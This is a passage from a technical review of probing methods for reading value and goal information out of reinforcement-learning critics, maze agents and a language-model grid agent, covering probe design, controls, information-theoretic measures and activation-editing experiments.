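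Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* that temporal-difference learning can produce features for multiplication when its only signal is an error in a number. The proof covers a family of environments they designed for the purpose, in which the correct value depends on products of pairs of input numbers. The critic has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and a single informative update makes its hidden features better aligned with those products. With d input numbers, the critic's response to the products is 2(d + 1) times as large as when only the output layer is updated, which is 22 times for ten inputs. An imperfect estimate at a later stage can also train the features at an earlier stage where there is no reward.

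The theorem shows that errors in the value can shape the hidden layer as well as the output, but not that the resulting features correspond to outcomes a person would recognize. The clearest hint of such a correspondence in a game-playing agent comes from Sokoban, where Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that their probe for the critic's value is indirectly counting the squares the agent will step on.

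### New levels and the actor's influence

A critic could memorize the values in a few familiar mazes, but those values would be of little use in new mazes. Training on many different levels should therefore favor features that generalize, such as the goal and its distance.

How well this works depends on the number of levels and on what the agent can see. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The opening scenes differ only in color and background, and the right move is the same in both. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so the first has a higher value. After training on 200 levels, the critic also gives the first a higher value. The features of the opening scenes that matter for play don't show how long each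 level is, so Raileanu and Fergus argue that the critic has to rely on details such as the background.

The opening scene of a new Ninja level doesn't show how long the level is, so the critic can at best estimate an average, and we should not expect a probe to find the distance to the goal. A maze that is visible all at once doesn't have this problem, because the critic can in principle compute the route.

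If the actor and critic share a torso, training the actor may also lead the torso to represent outcomes. When the cheese is to the left and the coin is to the right, the actor needs to distinguish them even if their values are equal. But when both are to the left, the actor, like the critic, could merge them, because it only needs to choose the next move. A shared torso therefore gives a stronger reason to expect information about the agent's direction than about the goal it will reach.

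Other training signals can have a similar effect. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent extra prediction tasks while it learned to find a hidden platform. When direction or location was useful for a task, training on that task led more of the network's units to encode that information. However, they measured units in the actor's branch, so this does not show what happened in the critic's branch.

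### What changes when the critic has its own layers

Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate torsos in PPO and two related algorithms on the 16 Procgen games. They used a nearest-neighbor method to estimate the mutual information between the features and four quantities, including value. For value, they used the discounted reward that the agent later received rather than the critic's output.

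The full PPO results add two quantities, the training level and the features at the next step, to the two given earlier. Each figure is the change compared with a shared torso:

| Information in the features about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The discounted reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
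| The features at the next step | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features became more specific to each level and much more predictable from one step to the next. The second change makes sense because the value at one step depends on the value at the next. The actor has less need for this continuity. In the assembly-line example, knowing whether to accept one part gives no information about the next. The critic's extra information about the level fits the Ninja example, though some of it is unavoidable because value can differ systematically between levels.

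The actor's 37% gain is more surprising, because the separated actor receives no direct training to predict value. Garcin and colleagues traced the gain to the data the agent collected. The critic's estimates influence which actions training reinforces, and in PPO this led the agent towards observations that contained more information about value. The share of that information that the actor's features captured did not change significantly. Some of the critic's 41% gain may have the same cause.

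Separate networks have more weights in total than a shared network, so the researchers also varied network size. The separate networks still performed better than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain their advantage in the games.

The four measurements suggest that a probe for the agent's next moves might do worse on a separate critic, because the critic's features contain less information about actions, and that a probe for the time left in the level might do better. None of the four measures an outcome such as which goal the agent will reach.

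### A critic that plays Pong

In an exploratory project on the two-player game Pong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues probed a critic that had its own layers. Their PPO agent trained against current and earlier versions of itself. The critic's values stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent, when the point was already lost.

The researchers tried to find the value inside the network without using value labels. They adapted Contrast Consistent Search, a method that looks for a direction in a network's activations that satisfies a logical constraint. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if the value is v from one player's perspective, it should be −v from the other's. The researchers trained a probe on pairs of activations from the two perspectives to follow this rule. An extra term in its training objective kept it from outputting 0 for everything.

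The probe had some success in the critic's late layers. In the critic's early layers and in the actor, it tended to pick up which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. These features also reverse when the perspective changes, so a probe can satisfy the rule by tracking them instead of the value. Probes trained with the critic's own output as the label served as a comparison.

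Finding game features in early layers and value in late ones would fit the prediction about layers, but the researchers judged the probes by watching them during play and did not score them numerically. Also, the side the ball is on is a fact about the present, and the ball's direction is at most a clue to who will win the point.

They took the even values as a sign that the critic was estimating value poorly. The values could also be accurate, because two well-matched players who rarely miss really do have about even chances until one of them misses. Either way, the critic is difficult to learn from because its output changes little until the outcome is obvious. They suggest trying games in which the agent can estimate its value better throughout.

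### Value signals in networks that are not critics

Two studies from 2026 found value-like signals in networks not trained as critics. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used temporal-difference learning to train a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. Before the model began its answer, the probe predicted about as well from fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer's hidden state as it did from all of them. The researchers call this small subset "value neurons".

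They then set the top 1% of value neurons in a layer to zero. Averaged over four layers, the model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons with unusually large activations. The experiment measured the model's answers, so it does not show that the model uses these neurons to estimate its chance of success.

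*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) probed robot policies trained only to imitate demonstrated actions. The label was 0 throughout a failed attempt and rose towards 1 as a successful attempt neared its end. Linear probes on the best policy features reached an R² of about 0.55 on new tasks. But random projections reached 0.39, and the general-purpose image models DINOv2 and CLIP reached 0.51, so much of the signal was available from the images without any training in robot control.

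The researchers also compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step, so the probe could not rely on either. It ranked the moment with the higher label first in about 92% of pairs, against 50% when the labels were shuffled. The probe could still have relied on visible differences, such as the position of an object.

The probe also helped choose among 16 possible action sequences. On a plate-pushing task, the success rate was 26.7% with the policy's usual choice, 33.7% with a random choice among the 16, and 44.3% with this selection method. The method also tried each option in a simulator and favored any that succeeded, so the probe was not responsible for all of the gain over random choice.

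Xu, Zhang and their colleagues looked for a value inside networks that do not output one, whereas a researcher who probes a critic already has the value and wants to know which events it reflects. A probe for value would score perfectly on a layer that contained only the value, but a probe for outcomes could not use that layer to distinguish the cheese on the fourth move from the coin on the third.

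## Fitting a probe and reading its accuracy

Probes are quick to fit and often score high, but a high score can have explanations unrelated to which outcome the critic's value reflects. Ruling those out takes more work than fitting the probe.

### Collecting and dividing the data

The researcher runs the frozen agent on many levels and records the raw observation, the critic's value and the hidden state of one or more layers at every step, then adds the outcome labels afterwards. Bush and colleagues collected 3,000 Sokoban episodes this way and fitted a separate probe to each of the agent's three recurrent layers.

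Researchers should split training and test data by level, not by time step. Suppose each maze has 20 stored steps, and a researcher puts a random 80% of all steps in the training set. A typical test step then has about 15 other steps from the same maze in the training set, all with the same outcome label. A probe that recognizes the maze from its walls can repeat that label and score almost 100% without any information about where the mouse is heading. Keeping all steps from a maze in the same set prevents this. Bush and colleagues scored their probes on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

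Splitting the data by time step does less harm when the label is a fact about the current state. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a chess program whose policy and value outputs share a torso. They removed duplicate positions and then split the data by position, not by game. Their labels, such as whether a player has both bishops, can change during a game. Every position in a game has the same winner, so a probe for the winner would need a split by game.

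### The formulas

For a quantity, such as the number of moves until the reward, a linear probe predicts

ŷ = a·h + c

where h is the hidden state, a is a list of weights with one for each activation, and c is a constant. The probe learns a and c, which are separate from the weights in the critic's output. In McGrath and colleagues' sparse version, the fitting procedure looks for the a and c that minimize

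(1/N) Σ_n (a·h_n + c − y_n)² + λ (Σ_i |a_i| + |c|)

over N stored states with labels y_n. The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Each AlphaZero layer has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, so without a penalty the probe could fit accidental patterns in its 100,000 training positions. The researchers chose λ, the strength of the penalty, using a third set of positions.

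For a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic probe turns the same weighted sum into a probability:

p = σ(a·h + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The probe predicts "yes" if p is above 1/2. McGrath and colleagues fitted this probe with squared error too. Log loss is more common. It equals −log p if the outcome happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With more than two outcomes, the probe computes one weighted sum for each and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

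McGrath and colleagues also balanced their data so that "yes" and "no" were equally common and guessing scored 50%. This makes accuracy easier to interpret, but p no longer matches how often the outcome happens in real play.

### Whole-layer and per-square probes

Each layer of the Sokoban agent is laid out like the board, with 32 activations for each of the 64 squares. A whole-layer probe takes all 2,048 activations as input. A per-square probe predicts each square's label from that square's 32 activations, using the same weights for every square. With five possible labels, it has 160 weights, while a whole-layer linear probe for all 64 squares would have 655,360. Bush and colleagues used per-square probes and a version with 1,440 weights that also takes the activations of the eight surrounding squares as input.

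A per-square probe misses information that the network stores elsewhere. If a maze agent's network represents "will reach the cheese" at the mouse's square, a probe at the cheese's square won't find it. In Sokoban, adding the surrounding squares hardly improved the probes on the agent's activations, which suggests that the network stores the information at the square itself. Adding them helped the probes on the raw board much more.

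A whole-layer probe has to learn about each location separately. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active at the square of the opponent's queen whenever the queen can be captured. A sparse probe might put weight only on the squares where this happens often and miss captures elsewhere, even though the channel represents those too. For an outcome that belongs to the whole episode, a possible compromise is to average each channel over the board, which needs few weights but discards the locations.

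Per-square labels are usually very unbalanced, because the agent never returns to most squares. Bush and colleagues therefore report macro F1, the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. If 80% of the labels are "never", a probe that always answers "never" has 80% accuracy. Its F1 is 0.89 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is about 0.18.

### Controls

Fitting the same kind of probe to the raw observation shows how much of the score comes from what is visible in it. In Craftax, the raw observation was enough for accurate predictions, but in Sokoban, probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. If the agent has a memory, the comparison should include earlier observations, because the probe on the hidden state could otherwise score higher just because that state contains something no longer in view.

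Even an untrained network can make a label easier to predict, because it mixes the input into many new combinations. Probing a randomly initialized copy of the network measures this effect. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes distinguished two classes of input, with chance at 50%. Their median accuracy was already 80.2% on one set of activations in an untrained network. After the network was trained, nearly every probe was close to 100%, so accuracy was no longer useful for comparing layers or stages of training.

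Shuffling the labels is a way to check for leaks between the training and test sets. Each episode's labels should stay together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this by swapping whole sequences of labels between examples. In the badly split maze data, giving each maze another maze's outcome would still produce a score of almost 100%, which would expose the leak. Shuffling the labels step by step would hide it, because steps from the same maze would no longer share a label.

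A control task measures how much a probe can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word, in the context of its sentence, as a list of numbers. The real task was to predict the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

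| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Nonlinear, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe is 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but it is also much better at memorizing, so the small gain may come from the probe itself. Layer 1 does slightly better than layer 2 on the real task but has lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1's higher accuracy may be only because the word's identity is easier to read there.

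Control tasks are harder to design for a game. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that they suit labels attached to single words, and that how to extend them beyond that is less clear. One option for a maze is to assign each square a random outcome and use the outcome of the mouse's current square as the label.

A probe can pass all of these controls by finding information that the network doesn't need. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on data where one property was the same in every example. This made the property useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' hidden states. Only an intervention can test whether the critic's value depends on what the probe finds.

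### Usable information

The activations never contain more information about the outcome than the input does. The network computes its hidden state h from the input x, so anyone who has x and the network's weights can compute h too. In information theory, this is called the data processing inequality:

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

where I is mutual information and Y is the outcome. For a recurrent network, x is the whole history of observations.

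Probes on activations can still beat probes on the input because probes are limited readers. Suppose the cheese is on the left or right of a maze, and so is the only open door. The mouse gets the cheese only if both are on the same side. Let x₁ be 1 if the cheese is on the right and 0 if it is on the left, and let x₂ do the same for the door. If the four combinations are equally common, a logistic probe on x₁ and x₂ can't reduce its log loss below that of answering 50% every time. Now suppose a network has two hidden activations:

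h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The sum of h₁ and h₂ is 1 when the sides match and 0 when they don't, so a logistic probe on these two values can classify every case correctly. The network has made the answer easier to read without adding any information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They choose a family F of predictors, such as all logistic probes, and define the remaining uncertainty about Y as the lowest average log loss that any member of F can reach:

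H_F(Y | X) = min over f in F of E[ −log f(y | x) ]

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing X:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

In the door example, the input has 0 bits of usable information for a logistic probe, and the hidden layer has 1 bit. If F contains every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, and the input and hidden layer both have 1 bit. For linear predictions of a number, usable information is essentially R² multiplied by the variance of the label.

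A probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can compute as well as on the network. In a deterministic game, a probe with unlimited computing power could predict the outcome from the first image by simulating the game and the frozen agent. Its success would then be no evidence of how the critic represents the outcome.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe usually has one or two hidden layers. In the door example, a probe with two hidden ReLU units can predict the outcome perfectly from the raw input, because it can compute h₁ and h₂ itself. If the probe is equally accurate on a network's hidden state, the network may not have computed either of them. Many researchers prefer linear probes for this reason.

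Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy, which is always to use the most accurate probe available. The average log loss of any probe gives a lower bound on the information in the hidden state:

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − average log loss

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) argues that a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information between a representation and the property being probed. It draws no information-theoretic distinction between a probe that learns the task and one that decodes it from the representation. It also objects to control tasks because they penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

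A strong nonlinear probe is better than a linear one for testing whether a critic has discarded the outcome altogether. A linear probe tests whether the outcome can be computed as a weighted sum of the hidden activations, which is the only kind of calculation the critic's output layer performs.

A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing, and sometimes the choice of label causes the low score. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes were poor at predicting whether each square was black, white or empty, while nonlinear probes did much better. On a randomized network, the nonlinear probes still got about 26% of squares wrong, hardly better than the linear ones, so their success on the trained network didn't come simply from computing the board themselves.

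*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player to move, and linear probes succeeded. With these labels, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the accuracy of linear probes rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. A disc's color depends on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is, in the same way that the mouse's success depends on the cheese and the door. A critic could represent "will reach the nearer object" instead of "will reach the cheese", so it is worth trying several labels before concluding that an outcome is encoded nonlinearly.

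When a nonlinear probe is needed, limiting its size reduces the risk that it computes the expected outcome itself instead of reading it from the critic's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang found that their nonlinear probes needed far fewer than the usual 1,000 hidden units. A smaller probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 80.6% on the control task, so selectivity, the difference between the two scores, rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. The researcher should also fit the same nonlinear probe to the raw input and to an untrained network, because a linear baseline would make the probe on the critic's hidden states look better than it is.

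Description length takes into account how hard a probe has to work for its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine one person sending the labels to another, who already has the hidden states. They send the labels in blocks, and after each block both people train the same probe on everything sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block needs. The total is

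L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 mazes with one label each and two possible outcomes. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe trained on them always gives the right outcome a probability of 90%, the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. A probe that has learned nothing general stays at 50%, and the total is 1,000 bits. If each maze contributes many steps, the blocks should consist of whole mazes.

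This score can separate cases that accuracy gets wrong. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's nonlinear probe was more accurate on a control task with random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones, because the probe needed much more data to learn the random tags.

### When the value gives the outcome away

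If states that lead to the cheese usually have higher values than states that lead to the coin, a probe on a critic can predict the outcome from the value alone, and these controls can miss that.

Suppose again that the cheese is worth 8, the coin is worth 4 and the discount factor is 1/2. The mouse mostly goes for the cheese when it is close, and the researcher has 100 states:

| Critic's value | States leading to the cheese | States leading to the coin |
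|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 35 |

A probe that predicts "cheese" whenever the value is above 1.5 is right for 45 of the 50 cheese states and 40 of the 50 coin states, so its accuracy is 85%. A linear probe on the last hidden layer can always implement this rule, because the critic computes its value from that layer as V = w·h + b, and the probe can use the same weights with a threshold.

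Training the probe on shuffled labels would not reveal the problem, because its accuracy would fall to chance as it should. Probes on the raw input or on an untrained network would probably score lower, because the trained critic's value is harder to read from either of those. The result would look like good evidence that the critic represents the goal, even if its last layer contained only the value.

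In a value-matched comparison, the researcher matches states that have different outcomes but nearly equal values, keeping equal numbers of each outcome at each value. Here, that leaves the 30 states with values of 4, 2 and 1. The value-only probe gets 15 of them right (50%). A probe that can read the goal's identity from the hidden state can still get all 30 right.

The researcher should match states by value in both the training set and the test set. Otherwise the probe may learn to rely on the value and do badly on the matched test states, even if the goal is decodable. Each group of matched states should also cover a narrow range of values, because in a wide group the cheese states may still have slightly higher values. To check the matching, the researcher can test a probe that is given only the value, which should score at chance on the matched data.

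Matching throws away 70 of the 100 states. Conditional probing, a method from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, can use all of them. It compares a probe that receives some baseline information B together with the hidden state to a probe that receives B alone:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's score, and the 0 stands in for the missing hidden state. If B is the critic's value, the second score in the example is 85%. The gain is then 0 if the hidden state contains only the value, and 15 points if it also identifies the goal. The 15-point gain looks small because the value alone already determines the answer in 70 of the 100 cases.

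The value-only probe should be as strong as possible. If the cheese states had middling values and the coin states had very high or very low ones, a single threshold would do badly, but a more flexible probe could still predict the outcome from the value. *Excess Separability* (2026) follows a similar rule in testing whether a language model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. Besides random labels, its controls include the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

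Matching states on value still leaves distance as a clue. Among states with a value of 1, the cheese is always four moves away and the coin three, so a probe could identify the goal from the value and the distance. If the outcomes are certain and the goals have different worths, the researcher can't match states on both value and distance. Giving the goals the same worth solves this problem, but then the critic has less need to represent which goal the mouse will reach.

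When the actor and critic share a torso, a probe can also predict the outcome from the actor's preferred action. For example, if the cheese is usually to the left, the probe can predict "cheese" from the actor's preference for moving left. To control for this, the researcher can add the actor's action probabilities to B, or compare only states where the actor prefers the same move.

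## Goal location and goal identity in maze agents

A probe's predictions are fairly easy to check in a maze, because a researcher can see where every object is and where the agent goes. Most of the early work on maze agents concerned an object's location, which can be read from the current image, rather than which object the agent will reach next.

### Channels that track the cheese

In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a mouse agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, and reaching it gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

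Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels without probes. They looked at a layer with 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations (32,768 in total), about halfway through the network. When they moved the cheese around a maze, the high activations in 11 of the channels moved with it.

They then tested whether these channels affect the mouse's behavior. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they track the cheese, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. They measured the effect at the decision square, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels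 affect behavior mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

The result was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Replacing the channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place, compared with 0.54% and 0.60% for 11 randomly chosen channels. At most squares the mouse has only one sensible move, so the average may hide larger effects at the few squares where it has a real choice.

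Mini and colleagues also found that setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. To score these edits, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to the chosen square. On 13×13 mazes, the score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 and 0.695 for all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target.

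The researchers also edited the layer's activations using a "cheese vector", the difference between its activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to represent cheese at a particular place, not a general desire for cheese or an expectation of getting it.

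### Cheese location in three networks

Other researchers trained probes on the networks from Langosco and colleagues to test whether they could tell from the probe scores what an agent was pursuing. They compared a network that goes to the cheese, one that goes to the top-right corner, and an untrained network with the same architecture. They reasoned that an agent must use its target's location to choose its moves, so the location should remain decodable in the middle and later layers, where they expected the choice to happen.

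They used two types of linear probe. One takes the activations at a single position and predicts whether the object is there. It is scored by accuracy, with a baseline of 50%. The other takes the whole layer's activations and predicts a coordinate.

The first prediction was that the cheese's location would be easier to decode from the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than from those of the other two networks. This was true of the later layers and also of the middle ones. The single-position probes also scored above 50% on the untrained network, as expected from the earlier discussion of untrained controls. This kind of network has connections that carry a layer's input past some of the processing, so traces of the image can survive without training.

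For the second prediction, they added a red gem, which the cheese-seeking network had no reason to track. They expected high scores for the mouse and the cheese and low scores for the gem, and found this pattern in the middle and later layers. The gem was harder than the cheese to decode from the input image, so its low score might not mean the network had discarded information about it. But the mouse was even harder to decode from the input, and later layers tracked it well. The gem's scores were also about the same in the cheese-seeking network as in the untrained one.

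The researchers describe this work as exploratory and note several limits. The location of the cheese would be just as useful to an agent that avoids cheese, so a high probe score can't show whether the agent seeks or avoids it. The method also failed to identify the corner-seeking network's goal, because probes could decode the corner's location from all three networks. The researchers initially treated probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the input image does.

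Comparing the three networks is still informative because the cheese is equally visible to all of them. Training a network to reach the cheese evidently makes the cheese's location easier to read in later layers. But a critic also needs the location to estimate how far away the reward is. If the actor and critic share these layers, the probes can't show which of them the information is for. The probes also don't predict whether the mouse will get the cheese.

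### Which object comes next

The Heist agent from the University of Cape Town master's thesis has several possible targets (three keys, then the rewarded gem), so a probe can learn to identify the current one. It is a PPO agent with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, and it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

Linear probes on each layer predicted the current target and the direction in which to move:

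| Layer | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The target is easiest to read in the middle of the network and becomes harder to read towards the output, while the direction is easiest to read at fc2. This fits the earlier prediction that a goal's identity can fade once the network has used it. The thesis describes the pattern as two stages: the network identifies the target, then computes how to reach it.

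The drop to chance at fc3 is harder to interpret. The thesis attributes it to the network compressing its information into the action probabilities and the value estimate, but that description doesn't settle whether fc3 is the action output, the value output or a shared layer that feeds both. None of these fits the scores well:

- If fc3 is the action output, it's no surprise that the target is gone, but the direction should be easy to read.
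- If fc3 is the value output, a single number could easily fail to show the direction. But the value should rise as the agent collects the keys and gets closer to the gem, so it should give some information about the current target.
- If fc3 feeds both outputs, it should contain information about both the direction and the target.

The probe itself may have failed, as the score for conv1a also suggests. Single channels in that layer detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, so a probe on the whole layer should beat chance. The decline from 99.3% at conv3a to 76.8% at fc2 is therefore better evidence of fading than the collapse at fc3.

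Even the 99.3% may be only weak evidence that the probe predicts the future. Because the agent collects the keys in a fixed order, the current target is blue while the blue key is still in the maze, then green, then red. A probe could identify the target from the keys that are left. It could also use the value, which tends to be lowest when the agent still needs the blue key. Comparing states with equal values would remove the information in the value, but not the information in the remaining keys. A better test would use mazes without locks, where the agent occasionally goes for something other than the blue key first. In those cases, we could check whether the probe predicts the object the agent goes for or still predicts blue.

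*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a six-layer transformer trained on recordings of goal-directed behavior in a grid world. The recordings did not label the subgoals, but linear probes could partly recover them. Probe accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. It fell near the output, but only in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, which suggests this decline can develop late in training. However, the network was trained to predict sequences, not value.

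An experiment in Crafter used a label that is less tied to visible objects. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) trained a linear probe on a PPO agent's hidden states to predict which of 22 achievements would come next. The probe was right 44.9% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for a uniform random guess. However, the episodes came from an expert policy, so the probe was predicting what the expert would achieve next, which may differ from what the PPO agent would have done in the same situation.

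### Redirecting the Heist agent

Mini and colleagues found channels devoted to the cheese, but the Heist network seems to use the same channels for all its targets. The thesis recorded the same walk through a T-shaped maze four times, with a different object at the end each time. Many channels followed nearly the same course in all four recordings but at different average levels. The correlation between recordings averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a.

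If the level of activation indicates the target, adding a constant to every activation in a layer might change the target. The thesis tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without the edit, the agent collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in conv4a made it collect the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it collect the red key first 52% of the time. Editing conv4a made it collect the gem first only 3% of the time, but an edit to conv1a raised that to 50%.

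The activations also change during the game. They are strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and move towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one conv4a channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant may therefore make the game look further along, as if the agent already had the blue key. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant sends the agent to the red key, which remains unexplained in the thesis.

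Another edit set the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent then always went to the remaining arm, although nothing blocked the others. When the objects were moved between arms, the agent still avoided the edited areas. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. So the agent uses these activations to decide where to go, but the experiment doesn't show that it uses them to decide which object to pursue.

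The shared channels might have contained separate features for each object. The thesis tested this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent activations as combinations of a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. These features were also shared between objects, and many could redirect the agent to different objects depending on how strongly they were activated. But most of these edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they may not reflect how the network usually works. Setting activations to zero is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range. Most of the results come from one saved version of a small network.

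### A language model in a grid

Some of the newest work on decoding goals in mazes uses language models, which makes it less relevant to probing critics. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that was given a text map of a grid and prompted to choose one move at a time. This agent has no critic, because no part of it was trained to estimate future reward in the grid.

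Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the whole map from the model's hidden state. Their probes took the hidden state h and the coordinates (x, y) of a square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units was right 75.7% of the time, and a linear probe 39.1%. Across all grid sizes, the nonlinear probe was right around 70% of the time. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

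But the linear probe could not have drawn most mazes even if the hidden state had contained a perfect map. For each type of square, it computes a score

a·h + bx + cy + d

and predicts the type with the highest score. For any given h, each score is a flat plane over the grid, so each type can win in only one convex region (one with no gaps or indentations). Real walls are scattered, with open squares between them. A fairer test would fit a separate linear probe for each square, or predict the goal's coordinates directly. The low linear score therefore doesn't tell us how the map is encoded.

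The nonlinear probe recovered approximate positions. It labeled 83% to 99% of goal squares correctly, but it often labeled neighboring squares as goals too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in 15×15 grids. The map was most accurate in the middle of the three layers the researchers tested.

They also compared hidden states from before and after the model wrote out its reasoning. The accuracy of the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while that of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. As in the Heist network, the goal's position became harder to read as the next move became easier to read, but here the change happened during the reasoning.

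Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to predict the length of the shortest route to the goal. After reasoning, the nonlinear probe had a lower average error than the linear probe (2.67 steps versus 3.13) but also a lower R² (0.36 versus 0.47), because R² penalizes large errors more heavily. Reasoning reduced the average error of both probes, but it lowered the nonlinear probe's R² from 0.40 to 0.36.

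In a grid with a single goal worth 1, the best achievable value from d moves away is γ^(d−1), so distance and value can each be calculated from the other. A probe for distance is therefore also a probe for the value of an optimal agent, and it can't show which of several outcomes the agent expects.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether editing the model's activations could change its move. They moved the agent or the goal in the grid, recorded the new activations and copied them into a run on the original grid, or the reverse. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, although the probes could decode the map from single layers. Copying all layers at once did change it, but that edit is much less targeted. If it covers the whole map, it is close to giving the model a different map, so it doesn't show which decoded facts the model uses.

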